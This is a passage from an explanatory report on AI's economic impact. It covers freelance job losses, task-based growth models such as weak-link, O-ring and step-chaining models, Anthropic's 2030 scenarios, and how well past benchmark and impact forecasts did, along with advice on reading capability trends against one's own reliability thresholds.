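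### Why a launch date is a poor measure of capability

Both cases use a product's launch to date a change in what AI can do, but ChatGPT's launch was partly a change in access. Translation software was widely available before November 2022, and researchers had found ChatGPT competitive with Google Translate and DeepL, not far ahead of them. A client who started using ChatGPT for translations that winter may have been responding to a convenient, much-discussed new product, and might have got similar translations from existing software a year earlier.

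Clients also take time to respond to a launch. The translators' losses grew after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but by then clients had also had a few months to experiment with ChatGPT. Qiao and colleagues' method counts any change after 14 March as an effect of GPT-4, even if it is a delayed effect of ChatGPT. He and colleagues had the same problem, and their imaginary release in August 2025 shows how easily a date in the middle of a rising trend can look like a cause.

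A new model launches for every occupation at once, but the size of the improvement varies by occupation. GPT-4 might have improved a great deal at contracts and hardly at all at tutoring. To test whether a jump in ability caused a jump in work, researchers would need each model's success rate on real jobs from each market, measured when the model came out, and the dates when clients started using it. None of these studies has both the success rates and the dates.

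### Freelance and junior work since 2023

Later studies also found that translators and writers lost work, and suggest larger losses. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of online labour platforms and found that demand for writing and translation had fallen by 20% to 50%, while demand for AI-related work had risen. The review dates from September 2025, so it doesn't cover the effect of later, better agents on freelance programmers. Pass rates on the Remote Labor Index have risen since then, which suggests that freelancers now compete with much more capable AI than they did in the earlier studies.

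For employees, the review reports that US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of staff aged 22 to 25 by 13%. Studies in Denmark found effects on employment and pay of less than 1%. Stanford researchers have since updated the best-known US analysis, often called "Canaries". *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

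The cause of the gap is disputed. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and software companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began cutting back around the time ChatGPT appeared. Beginners often suffer most when companies stop hiring, so a gap that opened after late 2022 could come from AI, the end of a hiring boom, or both. Comparing young and older workers at the same company controls for a slump that affects everyone equally, but not for one that falls mainly on beginners.

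The evidence on productivity doesn't clearly explain why employers would prefer experienced staff. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised the output of ordinary engineers by 27% and that of senior engineers by 42%, though the difference could be due to chance. In the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, novices tended to gain more than experts on simple tasks. But employers may not need novices for simple tasks that they can give directly to an agent.

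Employment in an occupation is also an average over employers, who may have quite different usefulness thresholds. A 19% gap could mean that almost every employer hires slightly fewer beginners, or that about one in five has stopped hiring them while the rest hire as before. In the second case, a graduate applying to a company that had stopped would face a sudden and complete change. Researchers could tell the two cases apart only with hiring records from individual companies.

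## Economic models: from tasks completed to jobs and output

Hiring records can show when an employer stopped taking on beginners, but not what the employer will do when AI improves again. To work that out, economists build models of how tasks combine into jobs, and how jobs combine into a country's output. In some of these models, sudden changes on single tasks add up to slow growth. In others, gradual progress on every task still leads to a sudden change in output, pay or the design of a job.

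### How many tasks lie near the frontier

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by how hard they are for machines. They suggest measuring difficulty by the computing power a machine needs. Adding up a column of numbers takes almost none, while walking over rough ground takes a lot. At any time, machines can do every task up to some level of difficulty I, and Φ(I) is the share of all tasks below that level. Φ(I) is built the same way as a benchmark score that counts flipped tasks, but it covers the whole economy.

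The speed of automation, like the rise in an average benchmark score, depends on how many tasks lie just beyond what machines can already do. The same yearly advance in technology could let machines do another 2% of the work or another 20%.

Korinek and Suh compare four ways tasks might be distributed by difficulty. In the first, "business as usual", tasks get harder without limit. A fixed percentage of the remaining tasks becomes automatable each year, so some always remain. In the next two, tasks are spread evenly between the easiest and the hardest, so either 5% of all tasks become automatable each year and none are left after 20 years, or 20% do and none are left after 5. The fourth combines the two shapes, with a burst of automation followed by a long tail of harder tasks. The 5- and 20-year timelines come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that AI able to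 do all human tasks was 5 to 20 years away. Korinek and Suh chose the distributions to match those timelines and did not measure the difficulty of real tasks.

In the model, employers give a task to machines only while capital also costs less than labour, so a fall in the price of AI can move tasks from people to machines, just as an improvement in its ability can.

### Half the work, twice the output

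Suppose AI does a share x of the work on a product instantly, and the rest takes people as long as before. A product that used to take ten hours now takes 10 × (1 − x), so each worker's output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − x)

That is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90% and 20 when it does 95%. If AI takes over another tenth of the original work every year, output grows like this:

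| Year | Share of work AI does | Output per worker | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 3 | 30% | 1.4 | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.0 | 20% |
| 7 | 70% | 3.3 | 33% |
| 8 | 80% | 5.0 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 10.0 | 100% |

AI takes over the same amount of work each year, but the ninth year adds more output than the first eight combined. This can happen without a jump in AI's usefulness on any single task. Growth at any moment equals the share of work that AI takes over per year divided by the share that people still do, so a steady pace of automation produces faster growth as the remaining work shrinks. If AI instead takes over a fixed percentage of the remaining work each year, growth stays constant. This is why growth in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario resembles that of the past century, while growth in their scenarios with evenly spread tasks does not.

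The formula assumes that no task can make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another, and it is 0 in this extreme case. In Korinek and Suh's model with unlimited machines, output per worker is (1 − Φ)^(1/(σ−1)) times its original level. At σ = 0 this is the formula above. At σ = 0.5, automating half the tasks multiplies output by 4 instead of 2.

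It also assumes that customers want the extra output. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in economist Alex Imas's newsletter, describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can now make ten a day but customers still want only about ten in total, the firm will fire nine people. If lower prices attract enough new buyers, it will hire more.

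### Pay that rises and then collapses

In practice the supply of machines is limited, which can make wages change much more abruptly than the share of automated tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour and σ is 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, because workers can concentrate on the scarce work that remains. Wages then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%, back to their level before any automation, because so few tasks still need a person that labour is no longer scarce and workers earn only as much as machines do.

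If tasks are spread evenly, the share that machines can do rises from 83% to 91% in about a year and a half in the 20-year scenario and in about five months in the 5-year one. That calculation holds the stock of machines fixed. Investment would delay the fall in wages, and in the scenario with a burst of automation and a long tail, wages collapse and recover once there is enough capital. Korinek and Suh write in a revised abstract that wages may rise forever if automation proceeds slowly enough. They also find that society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

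### Weak links and the date of the boom

In weak-link models, output depends most on the tasks that AI can't yet do, just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. If software accounted for 2% of the economy's work, for example, an infinite supply of free software would raise output by only about 2%, because 1/(1 − 0.02) is about 1.02.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit such a model to American history. They find that machines' productivity at the tasks they do has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gain from automation therefore comes mainly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, and it builds up over many years. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that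 harm may come sooner, because an attacker with a powerful AI system needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

This model's projections vary widely with its assumptions. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes its projections that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, in which everything improves at the pace of computer chips, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30% by then, because it expects automation to come earlier.

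The simple formula shows what that disagreement is about. Growth of 30% a year requires AI to take over 15% of all work in a year if people still do half the work, but only 3% if they do a tenth. People who disagree about whether AI will soon do most work can therefore use the same model and forecast very different growth.

It is also uncertain how strongly the weak links limit output. *GATE* (2025) describes another model of AI automation, which represents the relationship between human and AI labour with a single fixed number. The paper acknowledges that the real relationship is probably richer and shifts over time. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a growth model in which output can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

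### Jobs in which quality multiplies

Weak-link models describe whole economies, while *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies a related idea to one person's job. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a job's value is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task ruins the whole job. The ten-step task whose steps must all succeed has the same structure, but in the O-ring model the worker can also move time from one task to another.

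Suppose a clerk has five tasks and divides her time equally between them. Call the quality of each 1, so that her output is also 1. A machine can take over any task at quality θ, at a cost of 1.5 units of output per task, and her pay stays the same. If it takes two tasks, she has 5/3 as much time for each of the other three. Assuming that quality is proportional to time, output becomes θ² × (5/3)³, or 4.63θ². What the firm has left after paying for the machines is:

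| Tasks given to machines | Machine quality 0.92 | Machine quality 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Two | 0.92 | 1.004 |
| Three | 0.37 | 0.53 |

When the machine's quality is 0.92, the firm automates nothing. At 0.93 it automates two tasks at once, although automating either alone would lose money, and output rises fourfold. Gans and Goldfarb call this bundled adoption, and it can happen even if the machine's quality improves smoothly. The firm itself hardly gains when it switches, because almost all of the extra output goes to paying for the machines. The size of the jump depends on how much better the worker is assumed to do the remaining tasks with more time. Two thirds more time might help a clerk a lot with disputed invoices, but not much with reading a printed total.

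In this model, partial automation can raise a worker's pay because her time becomes worth more on the tasks she keeps. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another.

The prediction reverses when the last task is automated. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one more task. In the first, the worker would still have 19 other tasks, so the firm would still have to pay a worker. In the second, no tasks would remain, so the firm would save the whole wage. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks, and the essay predicts that truck drivers are at greater risk than management consultants, although exposure indices rank consultants higher. A reader commented that displacement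 in O-ring jobs should then be extremely abrupt, with workers becoming more valuable right up until they are displaced.

### Chains of steps that AI does in one go

Checking AI's work takes time, and that time can also determine when a firm reorganises. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or give it to AI and check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps in a chain, and the person then checks only the last one. If the check fails, AI repeats the whole chain, so the expected time is

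time for one check / (chance that every step in the chain succeeds)

A longer chain saves checks but fails more often. In one of the paper's examples, a hard step takes 6 units of time by hand and 3.5 to check, and the easy step after it takes 8 by hand and 4 to check. AI quality is a number α between 0 and 1. AI succeeds on the easy step with probability α and on the hard one with probability α¹¹. The cheapest arrangement at several levels of quality is:

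| AI quality α | Cheapest arrangement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Both steps by hand | 14.0 |
| 0.60 | AI does the easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.90 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both in a chain | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | AI does both in a chain | 4.5 |

Improving the AI from 0.60 to 0.90 saves 2.3 units of time, and improving it from 0.90 to 0.99 saves 5.9. At about 0.92, which Demirer, Horton and colleagues call a reorganisation threshold, the person stops doing the hard step and gives it to AI. The work changes at once, but total time doesn't jump. It only starts to fall much faster. On its own, the hard step would still be quicker by hand, at 6 units against about 8 with AI, but the person gives it to AI because they have to check the easy step anyway.

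The order of the steps matters too. In another example, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both in a chain and the job takes 24.2 units. A benchmark that scored the four steps separately would give the same result for either order.

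Demirer, Horton and colleagues looked for these patterns in data on which work tasks people give to Anthropic's Claude. AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance, and it was more likely to do a similar step when it also did the neighbouring ones. Workflows whose AI-suited steps were scattered used AI for a smaller share of their steps. For one of the two datasets, a language model supplied the order of the steps, though results were similar for business processes that practitioners had put in order. This is good evidence that neighbouring steps affect one another, but showing sudden reorganisation would require records of the same firms over time. Their economic model also assumes that a check at the end catches every earlier mistake, which would make long chains look safer than they are.

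### One clerk in three models

Suppose AI can do four of an accounts clerk's five tasks and fails only at the third, spotting duplicate invoices. If each task takes a fifth of the day, the weak-link formula predicts that the clerk can process five times as many invoices, limited by the time it takes to check for duplicates. The O-ring model predicts that the clerk will spend all day checking for duplicates, do it better and perhaps earn more, until a machine can do that too and the job ends. In the chain model, the duplicate check splits the AI's work into two chains, with a check after each. A modest improvement in AI could then lead the firm to run all five tasks as one chain, even while the clerk is still better at finding duplicates.

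The models therefore differ on when the clerk should worry. In the O-ring model, that is when only one task in the job is still done by a human. In the chain model, a task can be automated earlier if the tasks around it already have been.

In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that gradual technical change mostly shifts the boundaries between jobs gradually. Sudden reorganisation happens when the number of jobs changes, or when firms can divide work only at standard points, such as where one department always passes a form to another. Sudden changes in these models therefore come partly from how firms organise work, so the same AI system could change jobs suddenly at one firm and gradually at another.

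### Agents that work together

A firm could also give a job to a team of AI agents. In a November 2026 note introducing *The Economics of Intelligence*, his essay with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, Imas of Google DeepMind asks why the economy seems almost unchanged when AI agents can do exponentially more. He argues that a single agent is the wrong thing to study because firms compete as organisations.

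The essay separates two thresholds. Competence is skill at individual tasks such as coding or mathematics, and coordination is the ability of agents to work together. The essay argues that the visible transformation may come from coordination, which most benchmarks don't yet measure.

The reasoning starts from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation that firms stop growing when organising more work inside the firm costs more than buying it from outside. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while a hundred form 4,950. If agents could coordinate at much lower cost, firms could grow past this limit, and a few very large firms might replace many small ones. Better coding skills alone would not remove the limit.

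Imas expects the effects to show up in wages before employment or market structure. This fits Korinek and Suh's example, where wages collapse while people still have tasks that only they can do. But the coordination threshold is theoretical, and an index built from tests of single agents could rise for years without indicating how close that threshold is.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Anthropic published a model of the American economy that lets readers enter their own assumptions about AI. Korinek and Jones were among the five economists who built it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* treats every job as a bundle of tasks. AI can speed up a task, take it over, leave it alone or create a new one. Readers choose how capable AI becomes, how widely people adopt it, how much it does alone, how much more productive it makes people and how long displaced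 workers take to find new jobs. Three scenarios illustrate the range:

| Scenario | Output in 2030, compared with no AI | Total output | Share paid to workers | Paid to workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | $34.1 trillion | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion |
| Substantial | +8.3% | $36.3 trillion | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion |
| Extreme | +32.4% | $44.4 trillion | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion |

The last column, the product of the two before it, is almost the same in all three. In the extreme scenario, output is about $11 trillion higher than it would be without AI, and practically all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Growth reaches 15% a year, and knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10%.

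In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, most of it autonomously. Output is only 8.3% higher, which is the gain the formula 1/(1 − x) gives if AI instantly does 7.7% of all work. If AI instantly did half of all work, the formula would give a doubling. The gain is smaller because much of the economy isn't knowledge work, and in this scenario people still do most knowledge tasks without AI. Slow adoption thus turns a large change in ability into a moderate change in output.

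Anthropic calls the model a stark simplification. It leaves out advanced robots, recessions, government responses and the experience of individual workers. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible, and several doubted that Anthropic had allowed enough for AI speeding up technological progress. Anthropic also sells AI, though its scenarios do not present AI's effects on office workers favorably.

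According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on. Output alone probably couldn't show this, because if AI takes over 2% of all work this year, the simple formula gives about 2% more output whether AI eventually takes over 10% of the work or 90%. Adoption and the range of tasks that AI does alone would be earlier signs.

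### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect even very capable AI to change the economy over decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" means comparable to electricity, which transformed the economy slowly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) describes four stages. First researchers improve the models, then companies turn them into products, early users try those products, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around them. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun even in programming.

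Narayanan's main example is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced it with an electric engine and gained little. The large gains came from putting power wherever they needed it and laying out the factory around the assembly line, which took 40 years and required new training, hiring practices and labour laws. Narayanan therefore argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The programming studies give him some support, since AI increased lines of code far more than finished software.

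But a slow average can hide fast changes in adoption. Electrification took decades across all factories, but a single owner might have rebuilt in a year, and the workers there would have experienced the change all at once. Demirer, Horton and colleagues also cite electricity as a case where gains were small at first and large after reorganisation. Narayanan's history is good evidence about national output, but weaker evidence about a single firm or occupation.

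The best reply to his argument is that AI might speed up the adaptation he expects to be slow. In the weak-link formula, redesigning the work is one of the tasks people still do. If it stays that way, output will be limited by how fast people can reorganise, however good AI becomes at everything else. But AI might also write the missing software, train staff and plan the new workflow, and a firm can give its programmers a coding agent without rebuilding anything. Narayanan says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves, though he doubts that even this would put people out of work suddenly. Laws and trust would still take time to change, and so would contracts, because the other side has to agree to a new contract even if AI writes it.

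The speed of adaptation affects growth even if bottlenecks remain forever. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) distinguishes a permanent rise in the growth rate from a single large rise in output. Automating many tasks that depend on the remaining ones can raise output greatly without permanently raising its growth rate, and if it happens quickly, growth is explosive for a while. Suppose AI eventually does 90% of all work and output rises tenfold. Output would grow 26% a year if this took ten years, but 6% a year if it took the 40 years that factories needed to adapt to electricity.

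## Forecasting records: what extrapolating an average has got right and wrong

The growth models in the previous section take the pace of automation as an input. Forecasters usually estimate that pace by extending a line through past benchmark results. Several have published predictions early enough to compare with what happened.

### Averages are easier to predict than tasks

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) asked how well smaller models' results predict those of larger ones. The prediction errors were much smaller for the BIG-bench average than for its individual tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) groups this work with Finnveden's among attempts to predict benchmark scores by extending straight or S-shaped curves that relate scores to computing power or training loss.

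Averages are easier to predict than scores on single tasks because errors on different tasks partly cancel. Suppose a forecaster predicts scores on 200 tasks and is typically 20 points off on each. If the errors are independent, the forecast of the average is typically off by about 1.4 points. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, it is off by about 6.5. In both cases the forecaster can predict the average well and still be of little help to someone who cares about one of the tasks.

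In late 2024, *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* still described predicting performance on a range of single tasks with little compute as an open problem. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this is difficult because fitting a separate curve for every task and model family takes many expensive training runs, while a curve based on three to five models may be badly wrong. Researchers therefore began to pool the results of many public models from different developers.

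Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict a model's results over the last 80% of training from its results over the first 20%. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, a logistic curve that converts average loss into accuracy, had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss.

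Some tasks remained hard to predict. The network's error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, but 5.3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Always guessing BoolQ's average accuracy would have given an error of 7.0 points. The largest model in the tests had 12 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently. Each "task" is a whole set of questions, so even the single-task forecasts in this literature predict averages.

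### Whether the average will keep rising

METR's time horizons appear to grow exponentially, but a common objection is that every such curve eventually flattens. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. It put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025.

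An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The longest horizon METR had measured by June 2025 was o3's 110 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of about four hours. In February 2026 METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the episode as the leading example of announcing a slowdown too early, above decades of official forecasts for solar power and birth rates. But METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, was also too low. Starting from o3, it would have put the horizon at only about five hours by February 2026.

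The dispute depends heavily on how each side measures error. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fit the horizon itself. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds when the true figure is two seconds, it is wrong by a factor of ten but by only 0.3 minutes. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon is 14 minutes. When these errors in minutes are squared, the second counts about 2,000 times as much as the first, so the newest few models largely determine the shape of the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with METR's curve is unfair for this kind of reason, and that it uses only the data the curves were fitted to.

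Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic model and one for reasoning, which is training a model to work through a problem before it answers. A series of such curves can look exponential as long as a new technology takes off when the last one slows. The fit puts the inflection point for basic models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecasts are almost the same as METR's until July 2026 and then flatten. The forecasting model is hard to test because by then the best AI models had reached 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

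On this view, continued growth depends on researchers finding something else as productive as reasoning, and fitting a curve to past horizons can't show whether they will. For readers with no theory of their own, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the trend is seven years old, the chance that it lasts at least another s years is 7/(7 + s), or 78% for two years.

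### Forecasts of scores, checked a year later

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which 421 people predicted the best benchmark results at the end of 2025. Most worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
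|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record for forecasts a year ahead, but two of the errors look larger in log-odds. The gain on Cybench was almost twice the forecast, and the gain on SWE-bench Verified was about half. Some respondents had expected SWE-bench scores to climb quickly to around 90%, as scores often do once they reach the steep part of the curve.

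Expert panels have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

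In a comment under that post, a reader breaks the jump down by problem. The benchmark had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, each of the four best models had solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, two of which no earlier model had solved. So the best score rose from 7% to 33%, while the share of problems that a user could solve by choosing among all the models rose from 20% to 33%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was equivalent to two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

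In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, to predict the longest task length at which any model would succeed 80% of the time by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. The best measurement when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The same experts expected the task length to reach eight hours only around 2030. If it kept doubling every four months, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026, so their forecast implies a sharp slowdown.

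The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes, with dates and numbers, how AI might progress to superintelligence within a few years. The AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most qualitative predictions were on schedule, such as agents that impressed people in demonstrations but were unreliable in practice.

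That 65% is an average, and it depends on the averaging method. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead of over categories gives 75%, because seven of the 15 concern computing power. In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, partly by removing older predictions. An independent *AI 2027 tracker* (2026) rates 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and the rest as still emerging or untestable.

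### Ten forecasts about single tasks

Most of these forecasts concern averages, but Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten forecasts about particular tasks. In January 2026, its author chose two tasks in each of five areas, one that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance.

By mid-August the results varied widely. Several systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, though it perhaps couldn't write a publishable paper about them. Models had also finished two Pokémon games. But she had found no AI system that had organised a child's birthday party from start to finish, even though every component seemed to exist. Organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far off, which she put down to unreliability and poor judgement.

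Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A caterer and a mathematician would have drawn opposite conclusions from that average. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

### Forecasts of impact

These records contain far fewer resolved forecasts of impact. In the clearest one, respondents to the 2025 survey predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But even if respondents had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and assumed threefold growth, the top of the range many of them had in mind, they would have forecast $19.2 billion.

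The same forecasters predicted benchmark scores fairly well but overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of real-world effects were less accurate partly because forecasters had less good data to extrapolate.

*AI 2027* did better on revenue. It predicted $18 billion for its leading company, and OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion. It overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, largely because it started from an estimate of the existing speedup that its creators later lowered.

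None of these resolved forecasts is about jobs. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect the share of new recruits at 15 large technology companies who have at most a year's experience to stay near 7% until 2040, after falling from 15% in 2023, but that will take years to check. Forecasters also disagree about what a given capability would lead to. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, was set up partly to find where they disagree.

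The AI Futures Project has responded by forecasting from measures closer to impact. The milestone it forecasts is an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human programmers. The group was unsure which time horizon, if any, would correspond to such an AI. It now gives the most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. One forecaster in the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that uplift is 2 now, that the doubling time is five months, and that the target corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the target in spring 2028. If uplift were only 1.04 now, which he regards as roughly a lower bound, reaching the target would take 44 months, until 2030. Both cases assume the same doubling time, so the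 two-year difference comes from not knowing how useful AI already is.

The group also fits revenue to Epoch AI's index and finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points the index has risen. The fit links an aggregate score directly to an economic outcome, but it is based on past data, and the group expects growth to slow.

### The y-axis problem

Equal steps on the vertical axis of a benchmark chart usually don't mean equal progress, because the benchmark's designer decides how many tasks lie at each level of difficulty.

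On the theory section's benchmark of 100 evenly spaced tasks, a rise in capability from 120 to 125 lifted the score from 20% to 25%. If the designer had included 50 more tasks that become passable between 121 and 125, the same improvement would have raised the score from 13% to 50%, and people would have called it a breakthrough.

Equal gains in success rate also differ in value. For the company that needs Portuguese manuals, raising the machine's success rate from 50% to 60% saves nothing. Raising it from 60% to 70% saves €10 per text, and from 85% to 95% saves €25.

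Researchers often transform scores to make trends easier to read. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes logarithms of time horizons and uses item response theory to combine mathematics benchmarks. A straighter line is easier to extend, but the transformation also affects whether progress appears to speed up. Time horizons rose from nothing to about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5, then to 12 hours with Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that last step was larger than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale it was a little over one doubling, and neither scale is obviously the correct one.

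Comparisons that don't depend on the spacing between scores are safer. A higher score is still some evidence that one model is better than another, and one developer trails another by the same number of months whatever units the scores use.

### Reading a trend for one's own work

Someone who wants to know when AI will be useful for their own work should start with the success rate they need. In the MIT survey's projection, changing that rate alone moved the date by years. The rate also determines how much testing they need. To be reasonably sure that a system succeeds more than 80% of the time, a user needs to see 14 successes in a row, because a system at exactly 80% would manage that less than 5% of the time. The number rises to 59 for a 95% success rate and 299 for 99%. The company with the manuals, whose threshold is 93%, would need 42 flawless texts in a row.

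The next step is to compare results on the user's own tasks with that rate, before averaging anything. Suppose a consultant spends 70% of her time on contracts, 20% on spreadsheets and 10% on letters, and needs 80% reliability:

| | Contracts | Spreadsheets | Letters | Plain average | Weighted by her time | Share of her time above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 55% | 30% |
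| Model B | 70% | 65% | 65% | 67% | 69% | 0% |

A benchmark that weights the three kinds of work equally would favour model A, and weighting them by her time favours model B. But she can't delegate any of her work to model B, while model A can take over almost a third of it. She can use weights to add up the tasks that pass, but using them to average success rates first is misleading.

Tasks just below the threshold are the most informative about what will change next. The company might try every new model on the same 20 manuals and find four flawless in March and ten in August. That is a gain of 1.4 in log-odds over five months. Reaching 93% requires a further gain of 2.6, which would take about nine more months at the same rate. With only 20 manuals, though, the estimate is so uncertain that the true answer could be anything from under five months to never.

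Counting the faults in each manual would give the company more information than marking the manual right or wrong. If faults occur independently, these results imply an average of 1.6 faults per manual in March and 0.7 in August, and the company needs 0.07. If the number of faults keeps falling by the same proportion, reaching that level takes 13 months instead of nine. The y-axis problem therefore affects forecasts from a user's own records too, and these forecasts become more reliable only as the success rate gets close to the threshold.

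The experiments of Hu and colleagues offer some support for tracking a task directly. On nine of the ten question sets or groups they list separately, a version of their network that saw only a task's past accuracy predicted better than the logistic curve that used the true average loss. Adding the average loss to the network's inputs made its predictions worse on eight of the ten. These are small models in the middle of training, but the result suggests that a task's own history can be a better guide to its future than an aggregate measure.

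In Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work and the ten forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026*, people tracked tasks that matter to them. Neither compares the resulting predictions with predictions made from the aggregate trend alone.

Users should also keep testing AI on tasks it already does well. Hu and colleagues point out that accuracy on some tasks falls as models grow, even while the average improves. A company that stopped checking its manuals after 42 flawless ones would not notice such a decline until customers reported it.
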